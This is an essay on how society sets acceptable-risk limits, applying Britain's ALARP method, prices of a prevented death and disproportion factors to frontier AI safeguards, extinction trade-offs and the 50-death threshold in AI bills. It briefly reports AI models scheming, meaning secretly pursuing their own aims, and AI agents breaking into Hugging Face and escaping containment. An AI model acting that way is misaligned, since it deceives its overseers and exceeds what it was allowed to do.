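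The British figure for human cost comes from interviews with 167 people in 1997. Researchers asked what they would pay to avoid a particular road injury, then how large a risk of death they would accept from a treatment that would otherwise cure the injury. Combining the two answers gave a price for avoiding a risk of death. The method was a sensible way to help people think about tiny probabilities, but the sample is small to support decisions about chemical plants decades later, and the researchers didn't ask about pandemics or AI.

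The disproportion factor has a weaker basis, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Guidance for chemical sites later mentioned a suggested upper value of 10, but the companion guidance for inspectors said the factor should be at least 10 where a risk is on the edge of being unacceptable. UKOPA recommends 10 to any pipeline company that has not chosen its own factor.

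HSE has withdrawn both documents for chemical sites, including the one with the £1.65 million price. Its *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* now directs companies to a general page on ALARP. (COMAH is the set of British rules on major accident hazards.) HSE still publishes its older checklist, with prices from 2003.

A forum of companies and regulators has been writing more detailed guidance since 2021. The deadline for comments on the draft was 27 February 2026 (CATCH, 2025). A consultancy that helped to develop the guidance expected it to be published later in 2026 and said that regulators would then expect sites to meet it (*New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, Chemical Industry Journal).

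### Moral choices in the calculation

Richer people will usually pay more for safety, so a price based on willingness to pay depends on whose willingness the analyst measures. The British government uses one average for everyone, so a poor tenant's death counts the same as a rich landlord's. But the American value, about $13 million, is roughly four times the British one. If governments set their prices in proportion to national income per person, a death in Malawi would count for about a hundredth of a death in Britain. A company whose model could kill people in all three countries has to decide whether to use one price or several, and it can't settle that by surveying what people would pay.

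The factor of 10 is controversial for a different reason. At £2.5 million per death, it can oblige a company to spend £25 million to prevent one death, and a health service could save many lives with that money. The usual reply is that the company would not have given the money to a hospital, and that because it creates the danger and keeps the profit, it should pay more than the value of the harm it prevents. This reply is good for a private chemical company but weaker for a publicly funded operator, whose safety budget could otherwise pay for nurses.

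HSE also wants the factor to rise with the risk, which is another way of applying its equity criterion. If one group of neighbours faces a high risk and another a low one, the operator may have to pay five times as much to prevent a death in the first group as in the second. A utilitarian would object that the money could save more people in the second group, and would object to a strict limit on individual risk for the same reason.

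HSE also gives some kinds of death more weight, and doubles its price for deaths from cancer. Part of the reason could be the long illness that comes first, but if people simply dread cancer more than a fall from a roof, a government that follows their preferences will save fewer lives for the same money. HSE also told inspectors to give more weight to events such as a major explosion in a built-up area. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2021) describes draft guidance that includes an "aversion disproportion factor". An analyst who applies both a dread weight and a factor of 10 should check that she has not counted the same concern twice.

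HSE's checklist also lets operators discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year. At that rate, a death prevented in 30 years counts for about 64% of a death prevented now. The discount rate for future costs is higher, at 3.5% or more, because HSE assumes that people will value safety more as they become richer. This difference favours safety measures whose costs come late.

The rules about costs are stricter than those about benefits. Benefits include reduced risk to workers, the public and the wider community, but costs include only what the operator loses. If a safer process makes a drug more expensive, the patients' extra expense does not count. The operator must also subtract any savings, such as lower repair bills, from its costs. These rules stop companies from citing their customers' expenses to justify not reducing a risk, but they also ignore some people who would be worse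 off.

### A safeguard for an AI model

The table applies the same calculation to a hypothetical AI company whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and to a safeguard that would halve that chance. It gives the most the company would have to spend on the safeguard per year, using HSE's 2008 price.

| Deaths in the disaster | Deaths prevented per year, on average | Value at £1.65 million each | With a factor of 10 |
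|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | £0.8 million | £8 million |
| 1 million | 500 | £825 million | £8.25 billion |
| 8 billion | 4 million | £6.6 trillion | £66 trillion |

The result depends most on the number of deaths. Going from a thousand deaths to a million multiplies the result by 1,000, whereas the factor multiplies it by at most 10, and replacing the 2008 price with UKOPA's raises it by only about half. If the safeguard costs £5 million a year, the company must adopt it for a million-death disaster even with a factor of 1. This gives some support to the view that setting risk limits is mostly a matter of measurement, because the death toll and the probability are both empirical questions.

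But when costs and benefits are closer together, the decision still depends on the price and the factor, and nobody can measure which factor is correct. For the thousand-death disaster, the company must buy the £5 million safeguard at a factor of 10 but may refuse it at a factor of 3. For the million-death disaster, if the safeguard costs £2 billion a year, perhaps because it makes the model much less useful, the company must buy it at a factor of 3 but may refuse it at a factor of 2.

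The answer also depends on whether the company considers individual or societal risk. If the million victims could be anyone in the world, each person's risk is about 1 in 8 million per year, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. In that region, HSE's withdrawn guidance used a factor of zero for anything beyond good practice, although operators should still consider obvious and cheap measures. By that reasoning, the company would not have to pay for a safeguard that prevents 500 deaths a year. HSE avoided this result by telling inspectors to look at both kinds of risk and require a measure if either justifies it.

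A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is five times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The safeguard lowers the chance to 1 in 2,000, which is still above the limit. A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, so if a regulator applied the limit from Canvey Island to AI, the company would have no case for releasing the model even with the safeguard.

### Whether losing a race is a cost

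An AI company might say that the safeguard's real cost is losing its lead to a rival. The checklist lets an operator count lost production only if the loss is permanent. Oil left in the ground during a platform repair can still be sold later, so the oil company may count little more than the interest on the delayed income.

Suppose the safeguard delays a model by three months and postpones £3 billion in revenue. The delay costs about £26 million in interest at 3.5% a year if the customers wait, but the full £3 billion if they go to a rival and never return. With a factor of 3 and one year of benefits, the company would have to accept the delay in the first case but could refuse it in the second, even though the model is equally dangerous in both.

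The £3 billion is a sacrifice for the company, and the judges in *Edwards* did not exclude sacrifices caused by competition. But the rival gains most of what the company loses, and customers still get a model. As with marginal risk, every company in a race could use this argument to excuse itself. British chemical companies have less reason to argue this way because their domestic competitors are under the same duty, whereas an AI company's rival may be in a country where that duty does not apply. Market share appears in the checklist only among the things an operator could lose after an accident, and even then HSE would not require the operator to consider it.

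The company could also argue that its rival is more careless, so delay would make a disaster more likely. ALARP has a rule for safety measures that move risk elsewhere. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums. HSE told inspectors to subtract the added danger from the measure's benefit, but only to the extent that the operator controls that danger. A company does not control its rival's safety practices, so it could not use them to justify refusing the safeguard.

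Someone who cares only about outcomes will find this rule too strict, because a death is just as bad if a rival's model causes it. But the rule has a practical advantage, because an operator has much more evidence about its own drums than about what a competitor will do next year.

### ALARP in AI safety cases

Researchers in York have proposed using ALARP for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention them in their safety policies.

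Feakins and colleagues at York think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Existing AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but much of their safety argument concerns design decisions. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record hazards, reduce them throughout a model's life and document the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains.

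Feakins and colleagues give the example of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported reducing it from over 10% to under 1% with a training method called deliberative alignment. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer could accept the remaining scheming as a residual risk. Even after a tenfold improvement, ALARP would require the developer to list what else could reduce the risk and show that the cost of each measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction it would bring.

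The proposal is hard to apply to the largest disasters. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite", so even a negligible chance of one would be an infinite risk. In a single paragraph, they offer ALARP as a solution. The person responsible for the risk might choose to deploy the system anyway when the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

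But the ALARP calculation also doesn't work with infinite severity. If extinction is infinitely bad, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever, or until the only option left was to abandon the model. The calculation can justify stopping earlier only if someone assigns extinction a finite severity.

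One way is to count only the people now alive, at the ordinary price of £1.65 million each. Eight billion deaths then come to £13,200 trillion, and a safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £13 billion, or £132 billion with a factor of 10. These sums are finite, so an ALARP calculation is possible again. But leaving out future generations is a moral choice, and someone who counts them might not be able to name a finite figure.

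ALARP also applies only after somebody has decided that the risk is not intolerable. Feakins and colleagues write that stakeholders such as regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and that the "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. An AI company would probably be the risk owner for its model. Unless a regulator reviewed the decision, the company would be judging whether its own safeguards had become too expensive.

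### Vagueness, caution and missing standards

Critics of ALARP complain that an operator cannot know in advance what the law requires, since a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 can both be defensible. The European Commission argued instead, before the European Court of Justice, that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British workers less protection than EU law required. The court dismissed the case in 2007.

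Defenders reply that a fixed factor would be easier to exploit. A company that knew the number was 3 could arrange its estimates to reach 3.1. ALARP makes this harder because the operator bears the burden of proof and must test its assumptions. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE does not consider a cost less than three times the maximum a compelling reason to reject a measure. For the thousand-death AI disaster, a safeguard that cost £20 million a year would be about two and a half times the £8 million maximum, and the company still could not confidently refuse it.

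This reply strengthens the opposite complaint, that ALARP is too cautious, in the case of AI. Estimates of AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so on HSE's reasoning the company might have to consider spending £800 million a year to reduce the risk of a disaster when the best estimate justified only £8 million. Where serious harm was plausible and the science was too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure, HSE went further and told inspectors to invoke the precautionary principle. Even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of data, the recent review of British regulation criticised an overly conservative culture.

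Caution seems right when the harm would be irreversible and the safeguard is cheap. It is less obviously right when the safeguard would keep a useful medicine off the market, particularly because ALARP assessments exclude the patients' losses from the costs. An assessment that errs towards protecting a plant's neighbours can therefore endanger people who need its products.

The lack of settled good practice may be the largest obstacle to using ALARP for AI. In the chemical industry, most operators can rely on standards and never need to do a cost-benefit analysis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks the established regulations and standards that other industries use to set their safety requirements. An AI company would therefore depend much more on cost-benefit analysis, which is the part of ALARP that needs good probabilities.

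Where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit, HSE advises operators to compare the options directly, and cost-benefit analysis can help them choose. Standards can also develop over time. Once several AI companies use a safeguard successfully, a regulator can ask the others why they have not adopted it, without estimating how many deaths it prevents. But writing standards can take years. The forum working on guidance for British chemical sites began in 2021, and in early 2026 it was still consulting on methods that engineers had used for decades. An AI standard that took as long would describe models no longer in use, unless it covered general practices such as independent testing.

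### Growth against extinction

ALARP compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, but does not cover whether the activity is worth doing at all. The possible benefits of AI are so large that some economists and philosophers have tried to weigh them directly against the chance of extinction.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked when people should stop using AI that makes them richer but could cause extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. People can stop at any time and keep the wealth they have gained.

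They should continue using AI as long as the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk, which is 10 here, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones put that value at about 6 today, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people become richer, extra goods matter less to them relative to staying alive, so the value of a year of life rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

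How soon that happens depends on a number economists call γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction accepted |
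|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from a third to about 4%, with every fact about AI unchanged. The difference is even greater for a single gamble on unlimited wealth. With γ at 1, people in the model should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty, but with γ at 2 they should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance, because no amount of wealth could make their lives more than a sixth better.

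Economists can look for evidence about γ in how people save, work and buy insurance, and many prefer values above 1. But this evidence concerns people who gamble with their own money. Using it to set an acceptable chance of extinction also assumes that a society is entitled to gamble with everyone's lives on the same terms. The simple model also gives everyone the same share of the gains, which makes the gamble look fairer than it probably would be.

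Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods. If AI could double everyone's remaining years without making them richer, a person who wanted to maximise her expected lifespan would accept a risk of up to 50%. When Jones allowed AI to reduce mortality, the acceptable risk rose considerably, even for high values of γ.

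In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones used the price of a prevented death to argue for spending more on AI safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's yearly output per head. He also noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to fight Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. He found that, under many assumptions, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even if future generations counted for nothing. This is compatible with his first paper, because a risk can be worth taking and still be worth spending a great deal to reduce.

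In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only people alive now, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease unless medicine improves dramatically. He wrote that, for them, building superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

If an average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence could keep her as healthy as a 20-year-old, she might expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase her expected lifespan even at a 97% chance of extinction. As in Jones's model, the result depends on an assumption about value. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk would be 83%, which is still far above any limit a safety regulator has used.

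The 97% does not mean that people should hurry. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and with a year's delay those people would lose their chance of a much longer life. If the risk of extinction is 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile for existing people as a group when it lowers that risk by about 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's models, which include progress in safety research, the best course is often to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

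In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had examined the same trade-off on the utilitarian premise that everyone who might ever live counts equally. He calculated that reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If only existing people count, the acceptable delay for about the same improvement in safety is one year, and no discovery about AI could settle which premise to use.

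An AI company that followed HSE's rules could not use Bostrom's argument for haste. A delay would harm the people who die of old age during it, but the company may count only its own losses. Someone with a fatal disease could reasonably think that this rule leaves out the most important loss.

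## Whether agreement can make a limit right, and whose agreement

Some people accept that a risk limit contains moral choices but deny that the right body could get those choices wrong. They think that body's agreement makes the limit correct, so asking whether it is really correct is like asking whether Britain drives on the correct side of the road.

### Driving on the left

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). A convention solves a coordination problem, in which people care more about acting alike than about which way they act. Roughly, a practice is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects others to follow it and prefers to do so as long as they do. There must also be an alternative that people would have followed just as willingly if everyone else had. Keeping left meets this definition. It was the safe way to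 drive in Sweden until the country switched to the right in September 1967, when it became dangerous.

The level of a risk limit doesn't meet Lewis's definition of a convention. A company that sets a limit ten times stricter than its rivals' endangers nobody, unlike a driver on the wrong side of the road. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic unilaterally postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Risk limits also don't fit Lewis's assumption that people have roughly the same preferences about how everyone should act. The neighbours of a chemical plant want a stricter limit than its owners do, whatever limits other plants use.

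Coordination matters in a race. A company might spend six months on safety tests if its rivals did the same, but refuse if they would use the time to overtake it. If all of them agree on a limit, each has a new reason to keep to it. But the companies could coordinate on a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe just as well as on 1 in 10,000, and the choice would matter a great deal to the people exposed to the risk.

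### A range that morality leaves open

Thomas Aquinas's account of lawmaking fits risk limits better. Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, thought that lawmakers derive laws from moral principles in two ways. Some laws follow as conclusions, as a ban on killing follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others make a general principle specific. For instance, morality requires the state to punish wrongdoers, but the lawmaker has to choose the punishment. Aquinas called this second way *determinatio* and compared it to a craftsman giving the general idea of a house a particular shape.

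John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, developed the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). An architect who designs a maternity hospital can't make the doors a foot high, but can choose among many heights that would work. When a legitimate authority chooses within such a range, people have a reason to follow its choice, even if another would have been as good. A choice outside the range is a mistake, even if the authority followed the proper procedure. Unlike Lewis's conventions, Finnis's account doesn't require people to be indifferent between the options. A plant's neighbours can prefer a stricter limit and still accept that the authority was entitled to set the one it did.

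California's choice of 50 deaths over 60 is an example of *determinatio*. Developers need to know which risks the law covers, and no plausible reason for choosing 50 would rule out 60. Choosing 50 over 50,000 is different, because under the higher figure a developer would not have to explain how it manages the risk of an attack that kills 40,000 people. It is hard to think of a reason for having the duty that would justify such an exemption.

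Legislators have lowered the number from 100 to 50. An early version of California's bill used 100 deaths or serious injuries, as did New York's RAISE Act when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. The change did not come from a discovery that 50 was the correct figure. Either number may well be morally acceptable, although the difference would matter to the victims of an attack that killed 80 people.

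The range has no precise boundaries. If a legislature started at 50 and raised the threshold by a fifth each time, every step would look as harmless as the step from 50 to 60, but after 38 steps the threshold would exceed 50,000. That doesn't show that 50,000 is acceptable, just as the lack of a precise boundary between short and tall people doesn't show that everyone is short. So a legislature should compare each new figure with the reasons for the rule, not only with the previous figure.

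An authority can also do wrong by moving a figure within the range. Suppose tests suggested that a local company's model might enable an attack that would kill 55 people, and the legislature raised the threshold to 60 to spare the company. The people at risk could rightly object, though they would not have had that complaint if the threshold had been 60 from the start.

### Could everyone agree and still be wrong?

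This question helps to separate the conventional part of a limit from the moral part.

Even for electrical plugs, agreement only partly determines which design is right. A British plug has three rectangular pins and most European plugs have two round ones. If everyone in a country agreed on either shape, it would make little sense to call their choice wrong. But they could still be wrong to agree on a plug that gave children electric shocks.

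A speed limit outside a school is only partly a convention. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research group, estimated in 2011 that a car has about a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian it hits at 23 miles per hour and a 50% chance at 42. If a town unanimously chose a limit of 40 because nobody knew this, it would have made a factual mistake. If the adults knew the figures and chose 40 anyway to save a minute on the way to work, their mistake would be moral. But if they had chosen 21 over 20, there would be very little to be wrong about.

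The extinction limit is the hardest case. If every adult alive, fully informed, agreed to accept a 10% chance of extinction in return for an AI system that would cure every disease, children would still have a complaint, since nobody had asked them. Apart from the children, people who think an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody would struggle to identify a victim. People who think it matters whether later generations exist would say the adults had made a terrible mistake. Whether unanimous agreement is enough is therefore also a moral question, and agreement can't settle it.

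Some philosophers would reject the test because they think a moral principle is correct if people would agree to it under ideal conditions. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks what principles people could reasonably reject, is close to this view. If these philosophers are right, people in ideal conditions could not all agree and be wrong. Real legislatures can still agree on a wrong limit, because their members vote with limited knowledge, under pressure from lobbyists and without hearing from most of the people affected. So even if ideal agreement makes a limit right, California's adoption of its limit does not show that the limit is right.

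### What copying a figure proves

After Anthropic's AEGIS draft leaked, critics asked why its threshold for halting a model was so high. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered in a post that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the threshold came directly from California law and didn't absolve companies of liability. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

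Nathan Calvin of Encode had objected to the bill for two main reasons. In his post, which thezvi reproduced in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he treated the 50 deaths as only the first of several hurdles that together make an "absurdly high bar". He also complained that the draft would take away powers that state courts now have to protect the public. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths would address neither complaint, so citing California was at most a reply to other critics.

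Legislatures have good reasons to copy a figure from existing law. A developer that works in several places can then comply with one definition, and the legislature avoids reopening an argument that took months to settle. Copying is also some evidence for the number, because each legislature could have rejected it and didn't. But the strength of that evidence depends on why the first legislature chose the number and whether the new law uses it for the same purpose.

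Mowshowitz replied to Cimino that the thresholds "were always a compromise" between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. A compromise shows which figure both sides could accept at the time. It gives less support to that figure once the balance between the two sides has changed, and Mowshowitz thinks it had changed by October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

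California's bill uses the number to determine what large developers must disclose, while the federal texts also use it to determine when the government may stop a model. The California Assembly's analysis explains that the bill sets no standard for these disclosures. Large developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and a developer with poor safeguards can comply by describing them accurately.

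| Where the figure appears | What "more than 50 deaths or serious injuries" helps to decide |
|---|---|
| California's law | Which risks a developer must explain how it manages |
| FRONTIER Act | Which risks a developer must manage, and when the Commerce Secretary may halt a model |
| AEGIS draft | When Commerce may ask a court to halt a model |
| Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism | Which attacks count as major |

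American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. It would be odd to conclude that the police should be able to freeze an account only if it received more than $10,000 in cash. A form costs the bank a few minutes, while freezing an account can ruin somebody, so the two rules need separate reasons. (Nobody has adjusted the figure for inflation either. The original $10,000 would be worth more than $70,000 today.)

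The change of purpose could support either a higher or a lower figure. Halting a model is a far more drastic step than describing its risks, which is a reason to require a greater danger first. A reason for a lower figure is that a court would consider a halt only when a disaster seems foreseeable and imminent, and most people would want to stop a model that was about to kill 40 people. If a model had a 90% chance of killing exactly 40 people this month and injuring nobody, the expected loss would be 36 lives, but Commerce could not ask for a halt under the AEGIS draft. If another had a 1% chance of killing 60, the expected loss would be 0.6 lives, and Commerce perhaps could. This mismatch matters little when the rule only decides which risks to write up, but it is serious when the rule decides which models to stop.

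Mowshowitz argued that the figure works badly because the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, did less than $1 billion in damage and so would not have triggered anything. Cimino's post partly answers this, because he says the draft separately requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. The objection is stronger for halts. Cimino himself wrote that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power when needed, and a threshold borrowed from a disclosure law might be that high.

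Researchers have since begun to use the number. Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of how terrorists might use AI to cause a disaster. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper said the study counts an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He said it uses these thresholds because some frontier AI laws do. This is sensible for researchers who want lawmakers to be able to use their results, and Casper's warning that such an attack will eventually happen hardly depends on whether the threshold is 50 or 80.

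But those who copied the figure of 50 deaths didn't examine it independently, and a reader who later finds it in a state law, two federal texts and a Harvard study may wrongly think that four groups examined the question and reached the same answer. A senator who cited the Harvard study in support of 50, for example, would unknowingly be relying on California's legislature, which is where the study got the number.

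California has arranged to review some of its other figures. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, a state department must report every year from 2027 on whether to update the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers. The FRONTIER Act likewise provides for reviewing who is covered but not the death threshold. If every legislature treats the figure of 50 deaths as settled because another one uses it, nobody may ever review it.

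### What a fair procedure can do

A better defence of agreement starts from the fact that people will keep disagreeing about whether a large accident is worse than many small ones, whether future people count, and how much a company must spend to prevent a death. No argument seems likely to persuade everyone, yet a society needs one rule for each model. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, calls this combination "the circumstances of politics". He argues that majority voting then has a special claim to respect because it gives each person's opinion equal weight. Someone who skipped the vote and imposed the limit she considered correct would be treating her own judgment as worth more than her neighbours'.

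This is a strong argument for obeying a limit that a legislature has properly adopted. An AI company that considers the limit too strict should comply and lobby to change it. But Waldron doesn't claim that the majority is always right, and the argument doesn't depend on that. People who lose a vote on a risk limit usually think the majority made a mistake, and legislators who tighten a limit after an accident often think the old limit was a mistake.

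John Rawls distinguished procedures that make a result fair from those that only aim at a fair result. If several people make fair bets, any final distribution of money is fair, because there is no separate standard for judging it. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty, but a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. Choosing a risk limit is more like a trial. The limit is supposed to protect the people exposed from risks that nobody is entitled to impose on them, and a limit chosen by a fair vote can still fail to do that.

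Agreement can also be evidence that a limit is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority is when it chooses between two answers. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 74% chance. If each has only a 49% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 26%. So a large majority is good evidence only if its members are right more often than not about such questions and make up their own minds. The argument also assumes that a right answer already exists, so it can't support the claim that the vote creates one.

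Even a vote has authority only for the people it represents. California has about 39 million people, roughly one in 200 of those a global pandemic could reach. A resident of Malawi had no vote on California's law and will have none on a federal one. An American company that met a federal limit could tell an American neighbour that her representatives had chosen it, and she would have some reason to accept the limit even if she had voted for someone else. The company could not say this to the Malawian. It would have to show her that the limit protects her well enough, regardless of who agreed on it.

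Some political theorists argue that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. For frontier AI, that would mean something close to a world vote. An international treaty is more realistic, but governments often represent their own people badly, and a treaty that needs many signatures may end up with whatever limit the least cautious large country will accept. People born in the next century also could not vote under any arrangement.

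### Who should set the limits

Companies know their models best, which is a reason to let them set the limits. Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven, two Norwegian risk researchers, argued against this arrangement in a 2012 paper about offshore oil, where Norwegian operators set their own acceptance criteria. They used a standard economic model of choice to compare the best limit for an operator with the best limit for society. The operator's will generally be looser, because some of the losses from an accident fall on other people.

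If a disaster would cost an AI company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, a safeguard that lowers its probability by 1 in 1,000 is worth $1 million to the company and $10 million to society. If the safeguard costs $5 million, the company saves money by going without it. This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest and careful. Strict liability would help by making the company pay for other people's losses, but no company could cover the damages for a million deaths.

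The argument also applies to national governments. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will choose a looser limit than one that counts everybody's, and it may hope to gain tax revenue or an advantage over a rival country from the models the limit applies to. So if Abrahamsen and Aven are right that companies should not set the limits alone, there is a similar reason not to let the United States set them alone.

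Experts on AI policy seem to agree with both conclusions. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. Of those invited, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 participants answered each question about who should set thresholds.

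| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular of the survey's 98 statements was that companies alone should set thresholds. Participants were almost as united about the reason, giving an average score of 1.54, the second-highest in the survey, to the claim that conflicts of interest can influence the process, and 1.44 to the claim that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold.

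The preference for panels needs more cautious interpretation because the statement listed nearly every group anyone might want to include, which makes it hard to oppose. It also didn't specify how the panel would decide when its members disagreed. If each group had a veto, AI companies could block any limit they disliked. If the panel voted, whoever chose its members could largely determine the result.

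The participants also wanted some groups to provide more input than others. Academic institutions scored highest (1.43), AI companies (1.12) scored about the same as the people most affected by the risks (1.04), and the general public scored lowest (0.66). Some participants worried that the public and those most affected often lack the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. That concern is fair when estimating how likely an attack is, but much weaker when deciding how much risk people should bear, because expertise in machine learning doesn't help anyone decide that.

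The sample has the same weakness as a national vote. Of the participants who gave their country, about 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation on the OECD's website, but it drew only 45 people, including several well-known AI researchers. The team calls its findings suggestive and notes that the survey's many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

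Participants agreed much less about how to justify a limit than about who should set it. Basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.59. Participants were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life. This lends some support to Waldron's view that people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about what it should produce. It also means that a panel can't work out from the survey which limit to choose.

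### What the public would tolerate

Polls suggest that many people want strict limits on AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and its question didn't cover what people would give up for them. Nothing can literally be proven safe, so respondents presumably had some small risk in mind, but the poll doesn't show whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

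In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon, members of a civic group and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. They asked whether the risk of each was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. The participants wanted most of the 30 to be safer, which undermines Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance by trial and error. A similar survey about AI could ask people in several countries how many deaths a year they would accept from it, and for which benefits.

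Such a survey would be useful to a legislature, which has a democratic reason to care what people want. But the majority might demand an absurd level of safety from a helpful technology, or accept a risk that falls mostly on foreigners. Critics could therefore still argue that people were wrong to support the limit the survey found.

### Stating the limit openly

The main benefit of publishing a limit as a number is accountability, since outsiders can dispute the number and later check whether the company kept to it. A number also makes it harder to treat similar cases differently. If a regulator halts one company's model at a 0.1% risk and allows another's at 1%, a published limit of 0.5% would show the inconsistency. Without a number, an official could call either risk "unacceptable" or "low" to suit the decision.

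According to La Nación, Dario Amodei's outline for legislation would let government agencies or authorised third parties block models that pose an "unacceptable risk". Everyone can support that wording, because each reader supplies her own idea of what is unacceptable.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also criticises people who imagine AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. He is right that this makes a single forecast misleading, but it is a reason for a limit. If developers can lower the risk by working harder on safety, they need to know how low it has to be before they may stop.

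Opponents of numerical limits worry about false precision. A participant in Schuett and colleagues' consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey's experts also gave only weak support to the statement that thresholds should be quantitative, at least as a range. It averaged 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share for any statement. The experts agreed much more strongly that thresholds should be justified (1.42). A regulator can reduce the problem of false precision by publishing the limit as a range and stating how confident an evaluator must be that a model is below it. Setting that confidence level is a further value choice, because raising it protects the people exposed but makes the limit harder for the developer to meet.

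Companies can also game a number. When banks began to report cash deposits above $10,000, some customers started to split their deposits into smaller amounts. An AI company could likewise adjust its risk estimates to stay just below a limit. The experts recognised this danger, which economists know as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The statement they supported most, with an average of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold. They were evenly balanced on whether to avoid strict rules that forbid deployment above a risk threshold. But vague words are at least as easy to game, because a company that promises to keep its risk "low" doesn't need to manipulate an estimate.

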